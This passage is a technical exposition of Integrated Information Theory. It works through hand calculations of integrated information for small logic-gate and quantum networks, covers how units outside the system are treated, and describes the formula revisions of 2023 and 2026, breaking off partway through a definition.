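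| Units in the original network | Fauré and Kaji | Tonello |
|---|---|---|
| One with 3 states, one with 2 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| One with 4 states, one with 3 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Two with 3 states, one with 2 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Even the highest correlation accounts for less than a third of the variation in Φ. Some networks with a Φ of zero had binary versions with a Φ above zero, and the reverse also happened. Modeling units as binary, which biologists do for convenience, can therefore change whether a system counts as integrated.

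The choice matters for IIT because Marshall and colleagues now allow only two-state units. On their view, a three-level quantity must describe smaller two-state parts. Fauré and Kaji's switches fit this idea, but p53 doesn't consist of two switches. Its level is the concentration of many molecules, so one would look for the real units among those molecules.

### When a binary code breaks the product rule

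The p53 model is deterministic, so its binary versions can't violate the product rule. A noisy unit can. Suppose a three-state unit always moves from state 0 to either state 1 or state 2, with equal probability, and a modeller codes the states as 00, 01 and 10:

| Next state | Code | Actual probability | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 01 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
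| None | 11 | 0 | 1/4 |

Exactly one bit is ON after every such move, so the bits are perfectly anticorrelated. Each is ON half the time, so the product rule gives a probability of 1/4 to 11, a code with no meaning, and 1/4 to staying in state 0, which never happens. PyPhi will accept the two bits' separate probabilities without an error.

Coding the states as 00, 10 and 11 instead makes the product rule hold for this move, because the first bit is certain to turn ON and the second has an even chance of doing so. But this code fails for a unit that moves from state 0 to either 0 or 2, which the first code handles correctly.

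If the unit can reach all three states from the same starting state, no code that assigns one pair of bits to each state works. The unused pair has zero probability only if one of the bits has zero probability of taking its value in that pair, and this also rules out one of the three pairs in use.

Using both 01 and 10 for state 1 leaves no pair unused, but it isn't a general solution either. If all three states are equally likely, 00 and 11 must each have a probability of 1/3. The two bits' probabilities of being ON would then have to add up to 1 and have a product of 1/3, which is impossible because two numbers that add up to 1 have a product of at most 1/4.

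Gomez and colleagues conjecture that any system with many-valued units has a binary version that groups back into the original, if the bits can behave randomly. In their example, a move to state 1 becomes a move to 01 or 10 with equal probability. As described, this breaks the product rule in the same way. Applying the rule would turn a guaranteed move to state 1 into a 1/4 chance of state 0, a 1/2 chance of state 1 and a 1/4 chance of state 2. The bits would need a common cause to coordinate them, and that cause would again have to be found in the hardware. It is safer to model a noisy three-state unit with its three states than to convert it to bits.

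### Entangled quantum units

Quantum systems can break the product rule even when nothing about their state is unknown. A qubit is a quantum unit with two basic states, 0 and 1, and it can also be in a combination of them. Two qubits are entangled if their joint state can't be split into a separate state for each. In one such state, a Bell state, measuring both qubits gives 00 or 11 with a probability of 1/2 each, just like the two coin displays. But experiments have ruled out a shared local cause that fixes these results in advance, so there is no equivalent of the coin to add as a third unit. A shorter time step doesn't help either, because the qubits are entangled at a single moment.

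Albantakis, Prentner and Durham adapt the product rule by dividing the qubits into the smallest possible groups such that no qubit is entangled with one in another group. They then apply the rule between groups but not within them. This resembles merging each group into one unit, except that the analyst can still cut through a group when measuring integration, and any entanglement the cut destroys adds to the score.

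One test of the method uses a CNOT gate, which leaves its first input unchanged and replaces the second with the XOR of both. With ordinary inputs of 1 and 0, the results match those for classical gates. The first input alone and the two inputs together each have an integrated effect of 1 ibit, and the second input alone has none. With an input that produces a Bell state, the pair has an integrated effect of 2 ibits and neither qubit has one alone. The method also distinguishes entanglement from classical correlation. The pair scores 2 ibits if the input is a Bell state, but 1 ibit if the input is an ordinary even mixture of 00 and 11.

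The quantum version of the theory can't yet test whether a quantum system is conscious, because it calculates the integrated information of groups of units within a system, not φs, and covers only reversible changes. An AND gate isn't reversible, because an output of 0 could have come from three different inputs, so a quantum AND gate needs extra qubits that the analysis can't simply ignore. Measurement isn't reversible either, and Albantakis and colleagues know of no way to calculate the probabilities of its possible causes. It is also unclear whether a qubit remains the same unit from one step to the next, which matters because φs requires feedback between lasting units.

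Albantakis et al. don't claim that consciousness depends on quantum effects, but Rourk (2023), in *Comment on Albantakis et al*, argues that such effects may contribute to it in the brain. He proposes that electrons pass between dopamine-producing neurons through ferritin, an iron-storing protein, and help select which action a person takes. He wants IIT extended to systems that mix quantum and ordinary processes, and sketches a formula that adds up continuously varying signals and the strength of the links between neurons. The values it needs are unknown. The formula also doesn't compare the whole system with a version cut into parts, so it wouldn't measure integration in IIT's sense.

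Albantakis, Prentner and Durham (2023), in *Reply to Rourk, C*, take no position on whether the mechanism exists. They say that a model should include it if it matters at the scale of conscious experience, but they doubt that it needs continuous mathematics, since neurons and electrons are already discrete units. However, being able to count neurons and electrons doesn't make their voltages or the timing of their interactions discrete. They suggest building a small model to see whether the mechanism works and can be described in discrete steps, which would be a useful test of Rourk's proposal. The reply describes discreteness as a commitment of IIT, not just a simplification, so it doesn't answer critics such as Barrett and colleagues, who dispute that commitment.

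## What happens to everything outside the system

Because IIT counts only the power a system has over itself, an analyst has to remove the background units' contribution before testing a candidate system. For the human brain, Grasso and colleagues suggest that the background probably includes activity below the cortex, the supply of oxygenated blood, and the state of the thalamus cells that relay sensory signals. A chip's clock and power supply raise the same issue, which a later section discusses.

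The same unit can be background for one candidate system and part of another. In a six-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, four units form a complex with a φs of 0.27, higher than the 0.15 for all six together. The other two units form a second complex with a lower φs than the first. The units in each complex are background for the other.

The analyst can't delete the background and has to assume something about it, because it affects what the units inside the system can do to each other. In the OR/AND/XOR network from earlier, if A and B are the system, C is the background. A turns ON if B or C is ON, so B has no influence on A when C is ON. B turns ON only if A and C are both ON, so A has no influence on B when C is OFF.

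### Fixing, averaging or inferring

Suppose the network is in state 100 and the candidate system consists of A and B. The simplest option is to hold C at its present state, OFF. A then copies B, and B always turns OFF. Influence runs only from B to A, so φs is zero.

Another option is to average over C's two states with equal weight. A's probability of turning ON is then ½ if B is OFF and 1 if B is ON, while B's is 0 if A is OFF and ½ if A is ON. Each unit now seems to influence the other, and φs is about 0.37 ibits. But this average mixes two circuits, one in which only B acts on A and one in which only A acts on B, so the gates never influence each other in both directions during the same step.

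The remaining option is to infer C's state from other evidence. This doesn't help with effects, because the analyst already knows C's present state. For causes, the analyst needs C's state one step earlier, and the network's present state often gives some evidence about it.

IIT 4.0 uses all three methods. It fixes background units when calculating effects and infers their earlier states when calculating causes. Inside a complex, it calculates what a smaller group of units contributes by averaging equally over the states of the other units. If all three gates are in the system, C is no longer background. To find A's effect on B, the analyst averages over C, which gives B a ½ chance of turning ON if A is ON and no chance if A is OFF. According to Grasso and colleagues, equal weights ensure that any remaining power belongs to the smaller group, without assumptions about how often the other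 units are ON.

### How the rule changed

IIT 3.0, the 2014 version, also treated units outside the system as fixed and averaged equally over units inside it. It described the averaging in terms of "virtual elements", which are independent copies of an averaged unit, one for each unit that receives input from it. IIT 4.0 uses the same calculation but writes it as a product of probabilities.

In the December 2022 preprint of IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues fixed all background units at their present state for both causes and effects, so a candidate system had one table of transition probabilities. Marshall and colleagues used the same rule in *System Integrated Information* and called it causal conditioning. The version of IIT 4.0 published in October 2023 kept this rule for effects but not for causes, so a candidate system now has two tables, one for causes and one for effects.

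Grasso and colleagues explain that the analyst should take the background's present state into account because it gives information about the previous one. The three-gate network in state 110 shows what can go wrong otherwise. B is ON, which is possible only if C was ON one step earlier, but C is OFF now. The preprint's rule assumes that C was OFF earlier too, so no earlier state of A and B could have produced their present one, and the formula for causes divides zero by zero. Under the published rule, the analyst finds that only 111 leads to 110, concludes that C was ON, and gets a usable table.

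The published formula uses the present state of the whole substrate, whereas the glossary by Grasso and colleagues mentions only the present state of the background. These two approaches can give different answers. If the network is in state 111, the whole state shows that C was ON, because only 101 leads to 111. Given only that C is ON now, it is equally likely to have been ON or OFF before.

The preprint and the published paper also report slightly different results for the three-unit example described at the start. The φs of A alone is 0.06 in the preprint and 0.04 in the published paper, while the values for the pair and for all three units match to two decimal places. The change of rule could explain this, because it can't affect the full set of three, which has no background units, and it has the most room to affect a single unit, which has two.

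### The published rule in one formula

*Intrinsic cause-effect power* writes both tables as a single formula. If *s* is the state of the candidate system, *s′* its state one step later and *w* a state of the background, then

p(s′ | s) = ∏ᵢ Σ_w p(s′ᵢ | do(s, w)) × q(w).

Causal marginalization averages the probability of each unit *i* in the system over the background states, weighting each state w by q(w), and then multiplies the units' averages together. For effects, q is 1 for the background's present state and 0 for every other state, so only the present state contributes to the average.

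For causes, *s* is a possible earlier state and *s′* is the present one. If *u* is the present state of the whole substrate, the weights are

q(w) = Σ_s p(u | do(s, w)) ÷ Σ_s,w p(u | do(s, w)).

In words, the analyst starts with every earlier state of the whole substrate equally likely, keeps those that could have led to the present state, weighted by how probably they do so, and works out what share of the total goes with each background state. (*Intrinsic cause-effect power* adds further steps for systems whose units are groups of smaller units or span several time steps, which a later section covers.)

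### A and B with C as background

For the network in state 100, the effect calculation sets C to OFF, so A takes B's value and B turns OFF. The cause calculation averages over C's earlier states. Only 110 and 001 lead to 100, and C is OFF in the first and ON in the second, so each of its states gets a weight of ½. If C was OFF, A and B followed the same rule as in the effect calculation. If C was ON, A turned ON and B took A's value. Averaging gives A a probability of (1 + B)/2 of turning ON and B a probability of A/2, where A and B in the formulas stand for their earlier states.

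| A, B before | Effect table: A ON next | Effect table: B ON next | Cause table: A ON next | Cause table: B ON next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The pair is currently in state 10. According to the effect table, it will go to 00 with probability 1. The average probability of going to 00 across the four starting states is ½, so the effect score is 1 ibit.

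The cause table gives the probability of reaching 10 as ½ from 00, ¼ from 10, 1 from 01 and ½ from 11. These add up to 9/4, so their average is 9/16. The earlier state 01 accounts for 4/9 of the total and has the highest score, 4/9 × log₂(16/9), or about 0.37 ibits. Under IIT, 01 is therefore the cause of the pair's present state.

In the cause table, each gate influences the other, for the same reason as under equal averaging earlier. But φs is the smaller of the cause and effect values, and in the effect table A has no influence on B, so φs is zero. It would also be zero if C were ON, because B would then have no influence on A. A and B can therefore never form a complex by themselves in this network, even though each takes input from the other in a wiring diagram.

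### What the product discards

The order of the calculation matters. If the earlier state of A and B was 10, they went to 00 if C was OFF and to 11 if C was ON. Averaging these whole outcomes gives a different row from averaging each unit separately and then multiplying:

| From 10 | 00 next | 10 next | 01 next | 11 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of whole outcomes | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Product of each unit's average | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

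In the first row, A and B always agree because both respond to C, much as the two displays wired to one coin agree without affecting each other. Albantakis and colleagues use the product to remove such correlations, since they come from the background, not from the system's power over itself. The product also ensures that the new table satisfies conditional independence.

However, the table no longer describes anything the gates could do. It gives a ¼ chance of going from 10 to 10, which can't happen whether C is OFF or ON. Removing the correlation lowers the cause score too. With whole outcomes, 01 would account for half of the total instead of 4/9, and its score would be 0.5 ibits instead of 0.37. Removing the correlation also removes some of the system's own power, because the correlation depends on A as well as C. If A and B had both been OFF, for example, B would have turned OFF whatever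 C's state, and there would have been no correlation to remove.

The selected cause, 01, is also odd because it could not have occurred. C is an XOR gate that reads A and B, so if A had been OFF and B ON one step ago, C would now be ON. C is OFF, so the pair must have been in state 00 or 11. The rule uses the present state of the whole network to work out what state C was in, but not to work out what states A and B were in.

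Albantakis and colleagues accept that the cause IIT identifies for a system need not be what actually happened. IIT has a separate method for finding actual causes, which, according to Grasso and colleagues, starts from an observed series of states. There is also a reason to ignore C's present state here, because C is OFF as a result of what A and B did to it. Counting that state would include the system's power over something outside it, which would defeat the purpose of neutralising the background. This is a reasonable defence of the rule, but it means that "cause" in IIT does not have its everyday meaning.

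### When only the surroundings change

Because the background is fixed at its present state, a system's φs can change while the system stays the same. In the swapping circuit from the previous section, A and B exchange states only when the random unit C is ON. If A and B are both ON, they stay ON whether C is ON or OFF.

By the 2023 formulas, the pair A and B is a complex with a φs of 0.55 when C is ON (the next section explains how to calculate such values). When C is OFF, each unit copies only itself, so the pair's φs is zero and A and B are separate complexes with a φs of 0.28 each. Every change in C therefore merges or splits the complexes, even though A and B stay ON throughout.

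Albantakis and colleagues write that a system's causal structure depends on interactions within it, and that its environment matters only for triggering particular states. But under their own formulas, the environment can also matter in another way. C determines which of A's and B's connections work without triggering a new state in either.

Some dependence on the background is useful in a theory of consciousness. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that consciousness fades in early deep sleep, although the cortex's wiring is intact, because changes in the chemicals that regulate the cortex make its dense connections ineffective. A theory that ignored the background would have trouble explaining this. It is harder to believe that one random unit outside a system could split the system in two and reunite it from one step to the next.

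A unit that is physically stuck in one state differs from a background unit that the analyst holds fixed. Albantakis and colleagues show the effect of a stuck unit in a five-unit network with a Φ of 22.26. When they turn one unit OFF but leave it able to turn ON again, all five units still form a complex, and Φ falls only somewhat. When they fix the same unit in the OFF state, it can no longer belong to any complex, and the other four units form a smaller one with a Φ of 3.35. A silent neuron can therefore contribute to an experience only if it is able to fire.

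### How much of the surroundings to include

For the effect table, the model needs to include every unit that acts directly on the candidate system. Leaving out C in the swapping circuit, for example, produces a table for A and B that violates conditional independence. The cause table needs more units, because the analyst has to infer the states of those direct inputs one step earlier, and any unit could provide evidence about them.

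Suppose we add a lamp to the swapping circuit that copies C with a delay of one step. Nothing takes input from the lamp, so it has no effect on A, B or C. But its present state shows what C was one step ago, and under the published rule the analyst must use that information. With A and B both ON, the complexes are:

| C now | No lamp | Lamp ON (C was ON) | Lamp OFF (C was OFF) |
|---|---|---|---|
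| ON | A and B together, φs 0.55 | A and B together, φs 2 | None |
| OFF | A and B separately, φs 0.28 each | None | A and B separately, φs 1 each |

Without the lamp, the circuit always has at least one complex. With the lamp, it has none just after C changes, because A and B are then connected one way for causes and another way for effects. So under the theory, whether anything in the circuit is conscious depends on the lamp, even though the lamp has no effect on the circuit.

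A defender of IIT could reply that the lamp only reveals C's real past, and that the values without a lamp come from an incomplete model. But a circuit might have no lamp or other trace of C's earlier state, and a complete model of that circuit would still give 0.55 or 0.28. IIT argues for equal weights on the grounds that a system's existence can't depend on anyone's record of what it did. This result fits badly with that argument, because it makes the system's existence depend on whether the surroundings contain a record.

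The preprint's rule doesn't have this problem. With or without the lamp, it gives the pair a φs of 2 when C is ON and each unit a φs of 1 when C is OFF. But the rule fails in cases such as state 110 of the three-gate network. Giving C's possible earlier states equal weight would avoid both problems. However, in state 110, equal weighting would give half the weight to C having been OFF, which B's present state rules out.

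## Calculating integrated information for pairs of logic gates

For two gates, anyone can get from the table of transition probabilities to φs with pencil and paper. The examples below use the formulas that Albantakis and colleagues published in 2023. The numbers for the gates come from hand calculation, and published values confirm several of them. (Under a 2026 revision, in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, every error-free example would score zero, for reasons the next section explains.)

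### The formulas

Let *s* be the candidate system's current state, *x* a possible next state and *y* a possible earlier one. Intrinsic effect information and intrinsic cause information are

ii_e(s, x) = p(x | s) × log₂( p(x | s) / p(x) )

ii_c(s, y) = p(y | s) × log₂( p(s | y) / p(s) ).

The analyst reads p(x | s) from the effect table and p(s | y) from the cause table. The terms p(x) and p(s) are the equally weighted averages from earlier, and Bayes' rule gives p(y | s). Albantakis and colleagues call the logarithm "informativeness", because it compares a probability with chance, and the factor in front of it "selectivity", because it falls when the probability is spread over several states. The *x* and *y* with the highest scores become the system's effect state *e* and cause state *c*.

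To test integration, the analyst divides the system into two or more parts and cuts each part's inputs from the rest, its outputs to the rest, or both. As before, a severed input becomes even noise: the analyst averages the receiving unit's probability over all states of the units it no longer reads, then multiplies the units' probabilities together. The losses are

φ_e = p(e | s) × log₂( p(e | s) / p_cut(e | s) )

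φ_c = p(c | s) × log₂( p(s | c) / p_cut(s | c) ),

with negative values set to zero. The smaller of the two is the loss for that cut.

To find the weakest cut, the analyst then divides the loss from each cut by the number of connections severed, because cuts that sever more connections tend to cause larger losses. This number counts every possible connection across the cut, whether or not the circuit has a wire there. It is also the largest loss, in ibits, that the cut could cause. If a unit loses *m* two-state inputs, the average covers 2ᵐ input combinations, one of which is the real one, so the unit's probability can't fall below 1/2ᵐ of its original value. That limits the loss to *m* ibits, or one per connection.

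The minimum partition is the cut with the smallest loss per connection, and φs is the total loss from that cut. If several cuts tie, φs is the largest of their total losses.

### Two gates that copy each other

Suppose A copies B, B copies A, and the pair is in state 10. The next state is certain to be 01, which has an average probability of 1/4 over the four starting states, so the effect information is log₂ 4, or 2 ibits. Only 01 leads to 10, so the cause information is also 2 ibits.

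There are three ways to cut a pair. If B's influence on A becomes noise, A has an even chance of turning ON or OFF, and the probability of 01 falls from 1 to 1/2. Cutting both directions lowers it to 1/4. The losses are the same for causes and effects:

| Connections cut | Probability after the cut | Loss (ibits) | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| A to B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
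| Both | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |

All three cuts tie, so the analyst takes the largest loss, and φs is 2 ibits. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) lists the same three cuts and resolves the tie the same way. Neither gate takes input from itself, so each alone has a φs of zero, and the pair is a complex.

The swapping circuit's φs of 0.55 in the previous section comes from the same steps. When A, B and C are all ON, each unit in the cause table is equally likely to have copied itself or its partner. The selected cause, 11, has a probability of 2/3. Each severed connection lowers one unit's probability of being ON from 1 to 3/4, so the two-way cut loses 2/3 × log₂(16/9), or 0.55 ibits. The loss on the effect side is larger, and the one-way cuts lose the same amount per connection as the two-way cut.

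Because of the tie rule, a tiny difference between the gates can halve φs. Suppose A and B copy each other and are both ON, but B now makes an error one time in a hundred. Cutting B's input removes 0.976 ibits, cutting A's removes 0.990, and cutting both removes 1.966, or 0.983 per connection. Cutting B's input is now the single weakest cut, so φs drops from 2 to 0.976. If both gates err one time in a hundred, the cuts still tie and φs drops only to 1.93. No two physical gates are exactly alike, so a real copying pair would have a φs of about 1, not 2.

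Griffith (2026) also reports 2 ibits for the copying pair in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, but thinks it should score zero. He imagines a brain made of two identical hemispheres that only copy their states back and forth, and doubts that it would have a single experience, because the information is never combined. His alternative measures are based on synergy, the information that several sources provide jointly but none provides alone. A COPY gate has only one source, so the pair has no synergy.

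In the copying pair, each part depends completely on the other, which is the kind of dependence IIT's measure tests for. Griffith accepts that such mutual dependence is a consistent meaning of "irreducible", but he objects to treating it as enough for a unified experience. The formulas can't determine whether it is enough.

### Why a weaker cut can cost more

In a ring of three COPY gates, dividing the loss by the number of possible connections severed changes which cut determines φs. A copies C, B copies A, and C copies B. Cutting A's outputs severs two possible connections, A to B and A to C, although only the first is a real wire. This loses 1 ibit, or 0.5 per connection. Another cut keeps only the connection from A to B and severs the other five, two of which are real wires. This loses 2 ibits, or 0.4 per connection. The second cut has the smaller loss per connection, so φs is its total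 loss of 2 ibits.

Tanabe proves that in every ring of three or more copying units, the minimum partition cuts exactly two real connections, so a longer ring has the same φs. PyPhi's three-unit example, which has the same table as the first of the three coin counters described earlier, has a φs of 2 and a loss of 0.4 per connection, the same as the three-gate ring.

Albantakis and colleagues base the search for a weakest cut on their principle of minimal existence, that "nothing exists more than the least it exists". The ring fits this principle poorly, because one cut loses only 1 ibit while φs is 2. Marshall and colleagues reply that the loss per connection identifies where a system is most loosely joined, regardless of how large the parts are, and that the total loss from that cut then measures how much joins the parts there. If a few units link two large groups, the rule picks the link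 between the groups, whereas a search for the lowest total loss would often just split off a single unit.

Griffith points out that measuring how well a system resists every possible cut is a different goal from finding its natural dividing line. For the first goal, an analyst should not normalize the loss from each cut. The second amounts to looking for modules, which other methods find faster. IIT's rule makes sense for the second goal, but it means that φs is not always the smallest loss that a cut can cause.

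### Two AND gates

Suppose A and B are both AND gates, and each takes the current states of A and B as its inputs. State 11 leads to 11, and the other three states lead to 00.

In state 11, the effect state is 11, which has an average probability of 1/4, so the effect information is 2 ibits. Only 11 leads to 11, so the cause information is also 2 ibits. If noise replaces B's influence on A, A still has its own input of 1 but turns ON only half the time. The three cuts remove 1, 1 and 2 ibits, as with the copying pair, and φs is again 2.

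A system in state 00 is certain to stay there. But three of the four starting states lead to 00, so the average probability of reaching it is 3/4, and the effect information is only log₂(4/3), or 0.415 ibits. Those three states are equally likely causes, so each has a selectivity of 1/3 and a cause information of 0.138 ibits.

| State | Effect information (ibits) | Cause information (ibits) | φs (ibits) |
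|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 00 | 0.415 | 0.138 | 0 |

φs is zero in state 00 because an AND gate whose own input is 0 will turn OFF whatever the other unit does. Replacing the other unit with noise changes nothing, so no cut affects the next state. Griffith's average of 0.5 for this pair agrees. He weights each state by how many starting states lead to it, which gives 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 2.

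Once the pair is in state 11 or 00, it stays there. A single gate has a φs of 1 when the pair is in state 11, less than the pair's 2, and a φs of 0 when the pair is in state 00. According to IIT, the two gates therefore form a minimal conscious system when both are permanently ON and contain no consciousness when both are permanently OFF, although the wiring is the same and the activity differs only in whether the gates are ON or OFF.

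Replacing one AND gate with an OR gate leaves the wiring diagram unchanged but gives a φs of zero in every state the pair can enter. Regardless of the other unit, an OR gate turns ON if its own input is 1, and an AND gate turns OFF if its own input is 0. In each of those states, at least one gate meets its condition, so the other unit has no effect on it.

Under the 2023 formulas, a system's integrated information (φs) can exceed its cause information, as it does for two XOR gates that each read both units. In state 00, the possible causes are 00 and 11, so the cause information is 1/2 × log₂ 2, or 0.5 ibits. Cutting both connections lowers the probability of the current state from 1 to 1/4, so the cause loss is 1/2 × log₂ 4, or 1 ibit. The one-way cuts tie with this cut, so φs is 1 ibit, twice the cause information.

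This happens because the cut gives each gate its own noise. When the two gates share inputs, they always agree, so 00 has an average probability of 1/2 even by chance. The cut breaks their agreement and lowers the probability below 1/2. Griffith objects that a measure of integrated information should never exceed the information there is to integrate. IIT's proponents apparently agree, since the 2026 revision limits φs to that amount.

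### A chain with no way back

If A copies itself and B copies A, influence between the two units runs only from A to B. In state 11, the effect information is 1 ibit and the cause information is 0.5 ibits, because B's earlier state could have been either value. Cutting A's influence on B loses 1 ibit for effects and 0.5 ibits for causes. But B does not influence A, so a cut in that direction loses nothing and φs is zero.

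The chain shows why IIT cuts connections in one direction at a time. If every cut had to sever both directions, the loss would be 0.5 ibits and the chain would count as integrated. Marshall and colleagues argue that this would be wrong because B contributes nothing to the state of the rest of the system, and a part must both affect the rest and be affected by it. The binary counter and the feed-forward tollbooth circuit don't meet this requirement, so they scored zero earlier even though their next states were certain.

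### The OR/AND/XOR network

The three-gate network in state 100 has an effect information of 3 ibits and a cause information of 1 ibit, as calculated earlier. Three units have 22 distinct cuts, which is still manageable by hand. Three of them tie for the smallest loss per connection:

| Inputs replaced by noise | Cause loss (ibits) | Effect loss (ibits) | Connections | Smaller loss per connection |
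|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.208 | 2 | 2 | 0.104 |
| B's | 0.208 | 0.415 | 2 | 0.104 |
| A's and B's | 0.415 | 2.415 | 4 | 0.104 |

The cause losses are small because each gate is in the state that random inputs would produce three times in four. A is an OR gate that is now ON, and B is an AND gate that is now OFF. Since each of the two possible causes has a probability of 1/2, cutting both gates' inputs loses 1/2 × 2 × log₂(4/3), or 0.415 ibits, for either cause. The tie rule makes this the network's φs.

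Deciding whether the three gates form a complex also requires checking the smaller sets. Each single gate has zero integrated information because no gate takes its own output as input. The pair A and B also has zero, as shown in the previous section, and so does the pair A and C. When B is treated as background, its earlier state is equally likely to have been ON or OFF, so C, an XOR gate, turns ON half the time regardless of A's state. The pair B and C has zero for the same reason. The whole network is therefore the only complex.

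The older rule fixed the background for causes as well as effects. Under that rule, B is held OFF for the pair A and C, so the two copy each other and have a φs of 2. For the pair B and C, A is held ON, so B copies C and C inverts B, which also gives a φs of 2. The two pairs tie and share C, and Marshall and colleagues say that tied, overlapping systems exclude each other. The search then continues without them and arrives at the same three gates, although their φs of 0.415 is far below that of either excluded pair.

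Exact ties between equally good causes or effects may be a problem mainly for toy models. Barbosa and colleagues expect them to be "exceedingly rare" in physical systems, where connections vary in strength and units are somewhat noisy.

### Choosing a complex among noisy units

In the noisy three-unit example from the beginning, A and B form the complex, with a φs of 0.17. Adding C lowers φs to 0.13, and removing B lowers it to 0.04.

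Whether an extra unit raises φs depends mostly on whether it creates a weak point. Marshall and colleagues compared three networks of four noisy units, all OFF, and measured what share of each network's intrinsic information was integrated:

| Network | φs (ibits) | Share of intrinsic information |
|---|---|---|
| Four units connected symmetrically | 0.339 | 48.1% |
| Two strongly connected pairs with weak links between them | 0.148 | 21.2% |
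| Three strongly connected units and one loosely attached | 0.063 | 10.0% |

They also searched a network of eight units, in which A to E form a loop of strong connections. As they added units one at a time, starting from A, intrinsic information rose at every step. But φs stayed low through the first four units, because they could always cut off the newest one without severing a strong connection. The fifth unit closed the loop, and φs rose sharply. Adding any of the other three units lowered it again.

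The eight units split into three complexes: F alone with a φs of 0.49, the loop of five with 0.12, and the pair G and H with 0.06. F has the highest value because it depends mainly on itself and is less noisy than G and H. The three complexes share no units, so F's higher φs doesn't exclude the others. How conscious a complex is depends on Φ, so F's higher φs doesn't make it the most conscious of the three.

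### Why exact calculation stops at a handful of units

The formulas need only averages and logarithms, but the number of cuts grows very quickly. Tanabe counted the distinct cuts for up to eight units:

| Units | Distinct cuts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 4 | 150 |
| 5 | 1,061 |
| 6 | 7,896 |
| 7 | 61,888 |
| 8 | 510,313 |

These are the cuts for one candidate system. To find the complexes among eight units, the analyst also has to cut every smaller set, which brings the total to about 1.3 million. The analyst must calculate a cause loss and an effect loss for each cut, and the whole calculation applies to only one of the 256 states. Near the end of the table, each extra unit multiplies the number of cuts by about eight, and the factor is still rising. Even if the factor stayed at eight, a set of 20 units would have about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ cuts, which would take more than a year to check at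 a billion per second.

Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, identified this exponential growth as an obstacle to applying the theory to real neural data. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, describes nested searches over cuts, possible causes and effects, and subsets of units, and puts the practical limit at roughly a dozen units. He also notes that a small change in wiring can make φs jump, as with the copying pair, so an analyst can't safely estimate it from a similar network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) limits its exact calculations to networks of four and five units, for which it can compute every quantity.

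If a network is regular enough, a proof can cover more cases than calculation can. Mayeux considers a ring of error-free units in which each unit takes the XOR of itself and its next two neighbours, so it turns ON if an odd number of the three are ON. He proves that if the ring has at least eight units and the number of units isn't divisible by 3, the whole ring has a φs above 4 and every smaller set of its units has a φs below 4. The ring is therefore a complex at any such size and in every state. A computer has checked the proof line by line against the 2023 definitions. The proof requires every unit to follow the same rule and have the same pattern of neighbours, so it doesn't apply to irregular circuits.

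## Noise, determinism and states with several possible causes

Each row of a transition table shows which states can follow a given state. If a row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, only one state can follow, so the system is deterministic in that state. If several entries are above zero, the system is noisy in that state. Each column shows which states can come before a given state. If several entries in a column are above zero, the state has several possible causes, which IIT calls degeneracy.

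A system can be free of noise and still have degeneracy. The OR/AND/XOR network never errs, so each of its eight states has exactly one successor. But 110 and 001 share a successor, as do 010 and 011, which leaves two states that nothing leads to. By the 2023 formulas, this changes the scores as follows:

| State | Possible earlier states | Cause information (ibits) | Next state | Effect information (ibits) |
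|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 3 | 000 | 3 |
| 100 | 110, 001 | 1 | 001 | 3 |
| 010 | None | Undefined | 101 | 2 |
| 110 | 111 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| 001 | 100 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| 101 | 010, 011 | 1 | 111 | 3 |
| 011 | None | Undefined | 101 | 2 |
| 111 | 101 | 3 | 110 | 3 |

The network can be in state 010 or 011 only if someone sets it to that state. These states have no cause information because the formula would divide zero by zero.

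### Why reliable circuits scored highest in 2023

The 2023 formulas multiply the probability of the selected cause or effect by the logarithm of a ratio to chance. Noise lowers the probability of the effect. Degeneracy lowers the probability of each possible cause, and it also makes the shared state more likely by chance. Marshall and colleagues demonstrated this with a circuit of four units, A to D:

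| Circuit | Cause information (ibits) | Effect information (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, and a different rule for each unit | 4 | 4 |
| D goes to its usual next state only 60% of the time | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| D follows the same rule as A | 1.5 | 3 |

One noisy unit cuts the circuit's score by more than half, although the other three still work perfectly. This is because the 0.6 multiplies the score of the whole state, not just D's share. Even adding a useless unit that turns ON at random halves the effect information, just as splitting a state into two random versions does.

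A system of *n* two-state units can have at most *n* ibits of intrinsic information, and error-free reversible circuits reach this limit in every state. A circuit is reversible if its present state determines its past as well as its future. Marshall and colleagues concluded that a high φs requires high determinism and low degeneracy. The units must also influence each other.

The rings of XOR gates from the previous section show how high Φ can be in such circuits. Mayeux requires the number of units not to be divisible by 3, because the ring is reversible only in that case. If all the units are ON, each one reads three ON states and stays ON, so the ring never changes. Yet a ring of 20 units in this state has a Φ of more than 26 million under the 2023 definitions.

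Albantakis and colleagues described a six-unit network in which unit A is a bottleneck that exchanges signals with all the others. Many different states can therefore lead to the same next state, and the network splits into a pair and four single units. They suggested that a large conscious system needs specialised units that interact with little noise. They noted that the cortex has highly specialised units, and that its neurons are thought to interact almost deterministically when background conditions are well controlled.

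### The 2026 requirement for alternatives

In April 2026, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi revised φs in *Intrinsic cause-effect power* so that error-free systems score zero. They start with a single unit that copies its own state perfectly. An experimenter can set it to OFF or ON and see that it keeps either state. But if it is ON and nobody intervenes, it can only have been ON before and can only stay ON. They argue that such a unit can't make a difference to itself, because no other state is open to it.

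They therefore require a system to provide its own alternatives, and they measure these by intrinsic differentiation. If *s* is the current state, *e* the selected effect state and *c* the selected cause state, then

effect differentiation = −log₂ p(e | s)

cause differentiation = −log₂ p(c | s).

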